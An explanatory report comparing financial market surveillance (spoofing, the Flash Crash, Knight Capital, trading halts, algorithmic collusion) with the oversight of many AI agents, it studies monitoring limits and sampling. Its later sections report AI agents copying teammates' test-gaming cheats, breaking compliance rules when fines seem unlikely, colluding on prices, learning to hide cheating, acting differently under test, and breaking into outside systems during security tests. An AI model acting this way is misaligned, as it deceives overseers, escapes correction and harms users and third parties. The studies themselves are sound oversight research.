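From 2021 to 2025, events grew by 163% and FINRA's staff by 17%, so staff grew roughly as the number of events raised to the power 0.17. FINRA then offered staff a buyout and budgeted for only 3,812 people in 2026. The staff figures cover everyone at FINRA, including people who examine brokers or settle customers' disputes, so the number who work on market surveillance is much smaller.

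FINRA made about one referral for every 130 billion events in 2025. The number of referrals has stayed flat, which might mean that misconduct hasn't grown with volume. Much of the extra volume is probably computers revising their prices, since the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, according to the SEC. But the number of referrals would also stay flat if the staff could handle only so many cases, however much misconduct there was.

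People still have to review the many alerts that surveillance systems raise. Nasdaq (2019) said its US surveillance team reviewed more than 750,000 alerts a year, or about 3,000 per trading day. Brokers must also monitor their own customers, and some have far too few staff to do it. *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a broker that at times had a single employee reviewing alerts. The broker later added staff and installed a new system, but the system raised more than 15 million alerts, and hardly any got a meaningful review. FINRA and several exchanges fined the firm $1 million. A firm can reduce the number of alerts by making them less sensitive, but the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that FINRA also keeps finding poorly tuned alerts and reviews that fail to look across customers and products.

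Recording everything costs more than the SEC expected. In 2016 it estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would take in 14.6 trillion records a year and cost $55.8 million a year to run. The CAT took in 154 trillion records in 2024, more than ten times the estimate, and its first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, about 4.4 times the estimate. At 2024 volume, that budget comes to roughly $1.60 per million records.

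In March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved changes that it expects to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) now puts this year's total at $147.0 million, including $77.5 million for cloud computing. Part of the saving comes from shutting down some of the system's functions.

In November the SEC proposed taking control of the CAT from the exchanges and running it directly, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Market surveillance would then depend on annual budget decisions like those that have recently shrunk the IRS.

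### Orders that traders mean to cancel

Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose a stock trades at about $10.01 and a spoofer wants to buy it for less. He places a small order to buy at $10.00 and large orders to sell 50,000 shares at slightly higher prices. Other traders' programs react to the large sell orders by lowering their prices, and one of them sells to him at $10.00. He cancels the large orders at once, then does the reverse to sell his shares at $10.02. He makes only two cents a share, but a program can repeat this thousands of times.

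None of these orders looks illegal on its own, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders as prices change. A 2010 US law therefore defines spoofing in futures markets by the trader's intent to cancel an order before it goes through. Investigators infer that intent when a trader repeatedly cancels large orders on one side of the market once a small order on the other side goes through. Finding this pattern requires data on cancellations, but the SEC notes that its older system for requesting brokers' records covers only completed trades.

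The evidence in the first criminal conviction for spoofing included trading data and testimony. Michael Coscia used a spoofing program to trade futures for a few months in 2011. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act as decoys. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015.

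### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, described what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

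High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 CME's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

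Individual stocks kept falling because many automated traders had withdrawn. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most stocks were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their levels just before the crash.

The two regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account, and US prosecutors took almost five years to publicly charge anyone with contributing to the crash. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to keep large sell orders just above the market price and move them whenever the price approached. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

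People still disagree about what caused the crash. CME, which runs the E-mini market, objected that the fund company's orders made up less than 9% of volume and that it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. The CFTC later said that Sarao was at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. But he switched off his program at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on other days without causing a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that his orders were very unlikely to have caused this one.

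High-frequency traders also seem to have made the fall worse without starting it. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that these traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. The most plausible explanation is that a very large sell order, executed without regard to price, reached a market where traders were nervous and few were willing to hold what they bought. Sarao may have made that market slightly weaker. An investigator who examined each firm separately might have found nothing unusual at most of them.

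The crash led to the CAT, according to FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*. The SEC ordered it in 2012, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that it was complete, 14 years after the crash. It still doesn't include futures, so if the same thing happened today, it wouldn't contain the fund company's or Sarao's orders.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock brokers, had a much simpler accident on 1 August 2012, when it began using new trading software that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the new software reused a setting that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting still activated that function.

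That function kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes, Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The account ended up with positions worth several billion dollars.

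### Limits that act before people can

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached an exchange. Brokers must reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. The checks cover every order, so the computing they require grows in proportion to volume, but people only have to set the limits and handle exceptions.

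Exchanges have a second safeguard in case a broker's checks fail. Since 2013, US exchanges have rejected trades outside a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% above and below the average during most of the day. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchanges halt the stock for five minutes so people can look for errors and decide what they are willing to pay.

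Large falls also halt trading across the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in a different index, and the Flash Crash didn't reach it.

### Do halts help?

CME's five-second halt is the best-known success, because the E-mini stopped falling almost immediately. But we can't tell from a single case what would have happened without the halt. Market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and a group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed them and found that they had worked as intended. The market still closed down more than 7% on three of those days, which isn't surprising, since a halt doesn't change the news that led people to sell.

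Halts can also make trading harder. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in 471 stocks and funds a total of nearly 1,300 times. An exchange-traded fund is worth about as much as the shares it holds, so when exchanges halted some of those shares, traders couldn't tell what the fund was worth and hesitated to buy it. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The two thresholds were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the second one closed the market. On 7 January trading ended less than half an hour after the opening, and the authorities abandoned the rule that night.

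The most careful evidence concerns halts in individual stocks. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, compared halts on Nasdaq with similar episodes in which no halt applied. Halts tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders arrive at a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterward. Halts therefore seem most useful against errors and sudden shortages of buyers, when a few minutes let people notice that a price makes no sense. They don't calm a market that is falling for good reasons, and a badly chosen threshold for triggering a halt can speed up the fall.

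### Algorithms that learn to keep prices favorable

Human dealers once kept trading costs high on Nasdaq, and researchers noticed before regulators did. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Investigators later obtained recordings of dealers pressing each other to avoid odd eighths. A 1996 settlement with the SEC forced FINRA's predecessor to build an audit trail.

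Algorithms may produce results similar to collusion without leaving recorded conversations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for several rounds, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

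Such retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each seller earns $10 a round at the high price and $6 when they compete. A seller who undercuts earns $15 once, $5 extra, but then earns $20 less over five rounds of competition.

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found similar behavior among simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. When prices were informative enough, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously and to retaliate if someone traded aggressively. When prices were too noisy for that, they still earned more than they would have under competition. They all learned in the same way, so they all made the same mistake of avoiding aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses.

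The programs in these studies were simple and needed very many rounds to learn, and real markets change while an algorithm learns. But there is some evidence from outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German gas stations and found that where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

US antitrust law forbids agreements to fix prices, but it allows competitors to respond independently to each other's prices. If two programs separately learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to discover. The law on spoofing has the same weakness, because a program could learn that canceling large orders is profitable without anyone intending to deceive. Prosecutors could charge someone who asked for decoy orders, as Coscia did, but it is much less clear whom they could charge if the program learned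 the tactic on its own.

Joseph Harrington proposed in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that the law should instead ban pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a competitor for cutting prices. Regulators could run a company's program in a simulation, cut a competitor's price, and see how the program reacts. That would avoid the problem of intent. However, a program might retaliate only in conditions the test left out, and regulators would also have to distinguish punishment from ordinary price competition.

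### What investigators can't undo

Market surveillance can work with few investigators because software applies the same search to every order and groups millions of events into one alert. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, writes in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that the volume of data made spreadsheets and similar tools unusable for this work. More data requires more storage and computing, while the investigators' workload grows with the number of alerts that need judgment. If manipulation became ten times as common, a fixed staff would have to leave most of the new cases uninvestigated.

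A larger staff still couldn't have investigated Knight's error within 45 minutes. Exchanges can at least cancel a trade afterward, whereas nobody can recall a secret that an AI agent has leaked. But the exchanges canceled Knight's trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC's investigation ended 14 months after the error with a $12 million fine, about 3% of what the firm had lost.

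## Do these precedents hold for a population of AI copies?

These precedents hold only in part. Overseers can learn a lot from a small sample, and a developer that finds a fault in one copy of a model can often correct it in every copy. But fines don't deter AI agents, and copies of one model tend to fail together. In experiments, many agents also imitated a teammate's cheating instead of reporting it.

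Small inspectorates get a lot of help from the people they oversee, and an AI population may not provide any of it. Honest employees report dishonest ones, most people have a career and a reputation to protect, and each person decides separately whether to cheat, so widespread cheating rarely starts suddenly.

### Do honest agents report cheating?

Employees exposed more large US corporate frauds than auditors did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what AI agents do when a teammate breaks a rule. Each agent had to write a program and run it against several tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to write code that simply returned that wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

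The 17 experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of them cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

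In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them a method that passes the test. An overseer who catches a violation may therefore need to remove it from view as well as reject it, though Vaid did not test removal.

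Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

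In the networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% instead of 30%. In teams, their effect depended heavily on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted. These warnings are weak evidence that agents will speak up on their own, because the honest agents gave them by design.

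Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, was the exception among the six models. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. This result might not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The spread of cheating may also depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all the agents followed the rule.

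AI agents have shown little sign of whistleblowing outside the laboratory so far. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of misbehaving agents and notes there is no current evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

### Problems that no agent takes on

Agents can also let a problem pass without copying anyone's misconduct. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating even 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each would exceed the budget, so the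 software could not meet both goals and the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A test of one copy therefore doesn't reliably predict what a team of copies will do, and neither does a test of the same team on a different task.

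Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers in a team mostly kept to their own part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This evidence is only suggestive, because the AI model that labeled the behaviors knew how each run had turned out. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

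Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of them, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents, and teams on the news task to within a few points of that level for every model but one.

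Giving each user a separate agent creates further problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking. They compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own. When the users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%.

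Larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents did anything. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size.

Having a leader didn't help with group orders and bookings, where the problem was unread messages. One user in each scenario had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order either had the request from the start or was sent it in at least 94% of cases, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases. With Opus 5, 46% succeeded with nothing changed, and 73% succeeded when the software stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages.

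An overseer who checked these agents one at a time might find little wrong with most of them, just as an investigator might have found nothing unusual at most firms in the Flash Crash. She would also have to check how the agents work in groups, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of agents.

### What replaces fines and careers?

An accountant who falsifies records can lose a career built over decades, but an AI agent may exist for only one task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them.

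Regulators can still fine the companies that run agents, and those companies have reputations to protect. But telling an agent about a fine can backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

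When the instructions only stated the requirement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. Noncompliance saved the company $2,400, more than the expected fine, so the agent did Becker's calculation on the company's behalf. A likely fine of $7,200 brought compliance back to 100%. Five of the 12 models always complied even when the $2,400 fine was unlikely, so this weakness varies by model.

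By contrast, agents broke the rules less often after hearing about a real punishment. When the rule was stated more weakly and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but it complied 92% of the time when the instructions mentioned that another company had been fined. Vaid similarly found that adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents were responding to information about which conduct the people in charge would tolerate, and neither result shows that they feared anything for themselves.

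A developer can change an agent's conduct more directly than a tax agency can change a taxpayer's. It can train the model on examples of the right behavior, correct the agent's instructions, take away some of its tools, or withdraw the model. Training the model or correcting its instructions can fix a fault in every copy the developer runs, whereas auditing one taxpayer doesn't correct the others.

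The number of random audits needed to deter people rises with the population, but when AI copies share a fault, someone only has to find it once to correct it in all of them. If the fault appears in one of every 10,000 actions, about 30,000 independent checks will probably be enough to find it, however many actions the copies take, provided that the checkers can recognize it.

Correction can fail, however. Vaid describes research in which penalties during training taught models to hide their cheating rather than stop. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a developer could think it had removed a fault that still appears in real use. Withdrawing the model is more certain to work, but it causes more disruption as more people come to depend on the model.

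Someone must also be able to correct or stop all the copies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by who governs the agents. A company can correct or stop all the agents in a system it runs alone. If several companies' agents share a platform, no single company controls the whole system, though they may have agreed on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents. A developer also can't force an update on people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

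### How much are a thousand checks worth?

In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a code branch. In a repeated game where players could cooperate or betray each other, agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different tasks and come from different developers, but still much less than among people.

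The result is correlated failure, in which many members of a population fail in the same way for the same reason. This weakens some of the protections described earlier. Thirty human conspirators are much more likely to expose a fraud than one, because any of them might talk. But if thirty copies of a model always make the same decision, they are no more likely to expose it than a single copy.

Correlation also makes a sample less informative. Suppose an overseer checks n agents, each with a probability s of having some fault. Let r be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if their faults are unrelated to 1 if either all of them have the fault or none do. With independent agents, the number of faults in the sample has a variance of ns(1 − s). Correlation adds r × s(1 − s) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents, so the variance becomes

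ns(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative:

effective number of checks = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for groups of similar respondents, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from one AI model. The table shows what happens when every check comes from one cluster, such as agents with the same model, instructions and type of task.

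| Correlation r | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 1 million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Effective number of independent checks, rounded.*

With a correlation of r = 0.1, 1,000 checks give the overseer about as much information as 10 independent ones. Further checks add almost nothing, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r. Checking ten agents in each of 100 unrelated clusters works much better, making the 1,000 checks equivalent to about 526 independent ones.

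Measured correlations can be far higher than 0.1. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge each answer's correctness ten times. On the benchmark's balanced set of questions, the correlations between a model's repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

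Using models from different developers helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 language questions to nine models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models about as useful as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case on average. Both studies measured classification mistakes, so the correlation for misconduct among working agents could be quite different.

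Correlation also affects when failures happen. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving on any given day. If they are independent, about 100 misbehave every day, and an overseer who checks 299 of them will probably find some. If a single cause makes them all misbehave together, all 10,000 do so on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average is the same, but the overseer's daily checks usually find nothing. On a bad day her first check reveals the problem, though perhaps only after the harm is done. To learn how often bad days occur, she has to observe more days rather than check more agents each day.

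### What one tested copy reveals

Similarity between copies can also help an overseer, because testing a few copies can show how the others will behave in the same situation. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of nine agents the same information about two computer servers. Each agent had one job and one last chance to run it. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two. In four of the five models tested, nearly all the agents chose A after reading that it had recovered from a failure. Only six jobs ran, and B's two places went unused.

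An inspector can learn more about one AI copy by watching others than about one employee by watching another. The researchers used agents' choices in 11 groups to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would complete, and repeated this in 72 conditions. In 38 of them, the agents' choices did not vary. In the other 34, the predicted average was off by a mean of 0.056 jobs.

The remaining doubt is about untested situations, because details that seem trivial to a person can completely change an agent's behavior. In a related test by Ezaki and colleagues, the agents knew that server A might recover, but the latest status report still listed it as unavailable. With one layout of the report, 1.4% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried A, compared with 99.3% when a longer layout gave the same capacity figures.

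Okamoto and colleagues found that a routine workplace pressure could have a similarly large effect. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the rule was loosely worded and weakly enforced, none of the 12 models followed the rule more than 9% of the time. Testing only requests without an urgent deadline would have badly misled an overseer about some of the models.

Overseers should therefore test more situations instead of more copies. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how varied the agents' work is, as Ashby's law would suggest. If one model did the same ten tasks for every customer, the same set of tests could serve a thousand copies or a million. But general-purpose agents do far more than ten tasks, and users keep inventing new ones. Drawing test cases at random from records of real use covers common situations well but can easily miss rare ones.

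An operator can also make joint failures less likely by making agents differ. Ezaki and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different number, with no instructions about what to do with it. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, this raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, the average fell to 5.12. Different numbers made no difference with Haiku agents, which all still chose the same server, server A. Variety also makes oversight harder, because an overseer can learn less about the other agents by testing one.

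### Are AI agents easier to oversee than people?

AI agents are in some ways easier to monitor than employees. An operator can record everything an agent reads, writes and does, while most of what employees say and think goes unrecorded. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 violations and found that in 96% of them, the agent's written reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. The share without such a mention ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% depending on the model, and two of the most compliant models had the highest shares. Written reasoning can also leave out the real cause of a decision. Logs are useful only if the agent can't alter them, since auditors have trusted forged records.

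Investigators can also replay a failure with one thing changed, as Paliskara and colleagues did with the unread messages. Nobody can rerun Enron's last few years with a different auditor. But 46% of the failed cases with Opus 5 succeeded when rerun with nothing changed, so investigators need many reruns to tell whether a change made the difference. Those reruns can take a lot of computation. Running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

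Agents are also easier to test under identical conditions. Vaid isolated the effect of a cheat's label by showing hundreds of copies the same cheat and changing only the label. The researchers in Gujarat had to assign 473 very different factories at random and compare averages.

An overseer can even examine a model's internal activity, which no auditor can do with an executive. In a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid trained a simple detector to recognize the internal activity that appears when instructions permit cheating. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having permission to cheat, agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only an early sign of what such methods might do.

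Other differences make agents harder to oversee. They can act much faster than people can follow. In one Anthropic experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted only 117. Agents may also collude more readily than people. When Anthropic had them set prices and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

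AI models also change faster than the institutions that oversee them. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act is a poor fit for agents that adapt and take on new tasks, because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. The paper also argues that regulators can't oversee agents effectively through occasional checks.

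A company that runs many copies of one model on familiar tasks, and keeps complete logs, can probably oversee them more easily than it could oversee the same number of employees. It loses much of that advantage when the tasks are new, when the copies deal with other companies' agents, or when a single mistake could cause irreversible harm before anyone reads the log. An outside regulator is in a weaker position than the company, because it can read logs, replay failures and inspect models only if the companies give it access.

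## How are AI agents overseen today, and by how many people?

The people who use AI agents do most of the overseeing, but they check only part of what the agents produce. Software monitors much of the rest and passes a few cases on to human reviewers. Very few outsiders can observe an AI company from the inside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has six people working at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

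### More work than people can read

Anthropic told investors that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company's staff contributed in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to tokenfeed.

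An engineer who spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 180 hours a week to read 45 times as much at the same pace, but a week has only 168 hours.

The amount of code exaggerates the amount of useful work, but a reviewer has to read the unnecessary code too. tokenfeed reports that Anthropic published an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in productivity, with the caveat that it was almost certainly too high. The 130 employees Anthropic surveyed estimated a fourfold rise.

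Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists reviews of code changes among the safeguards that can block an action before it takes effect. Human reviewers still miss some faults, and tokenfeed reports that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of these. That figure doesn't measure how carefully people read changes before approving them.

Agents' logs are even longer than the code. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million, and Claude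 reviewed those and found no other cases as serious. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 400 years of full-time work to read the flagged ones alone.

People see very little of what Anthropic's agents do inside the company. Human reviewers get about 50 trajectories a week, each the record of one agent's work on a task, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's report. At half an hour each, one person could read them all in 25 hours. If software chose them because they looked suspicious, they reveal little about the work it considered safe. Random sampling at this rate would take six weeks to reach the 299 checks needed to rule out a 1% rate of misconduct.

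The blog also notes that a filter for chemical and biological weapons had an 11-month gap that Anthropic failed to notice and later disclosed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations involved at 133 million.

Requiring human review can halt work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused some of the riskier training environments for its unreleased models. Most training has resumed, but some environments will stay paused until people can review them by hand.

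### What developers check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee programming agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 12 used agents every day. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result. Some of this oversight took place before the agent had written anything, a stage that studies of people checking AI output tend to leave out.

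The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This would have missed the cheating in Vaid's experiments, where agents wrote code that passed a faulty test. Others assumed that an agent would follow its plan. Some felt so distant from code they hadn't written that they struggled to find even simple faults in it. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

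The interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through. The sample was also narrow, with only 17 people, mostly from one company. They were heavy users at well-funded companies, and the researchers expect less experienced people to have more trouble.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed usage records from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so the people best able to spot a mistake may also have the most to check after each instruction.

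### Too many requests for approval

Many agents stop and ask the user before they delete a file, run a command or send a message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests without paying attention to them. While trying to get a job done, users have to judge the safety of each step, often from long technical records that appear faster than anyone can read.

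Dangerous requests are harder for a user to spot when nearly all requests are harmless. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the user sees a dangerous one about every ten days. For their 2005 paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

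People who rely on automation may also lose the skills they need to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which she argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. They add that developers train models partly on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach a model to do careless work. Their position paper reviews other people's research, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. The older evidence from other kinds of automation is stronger.

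### Load limits and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in friction that makes users stop and think at important moments. They want the organizations that use agents to train reviewers to recognize fatigue, rotate those reviewers, and keep practicing their own skills.

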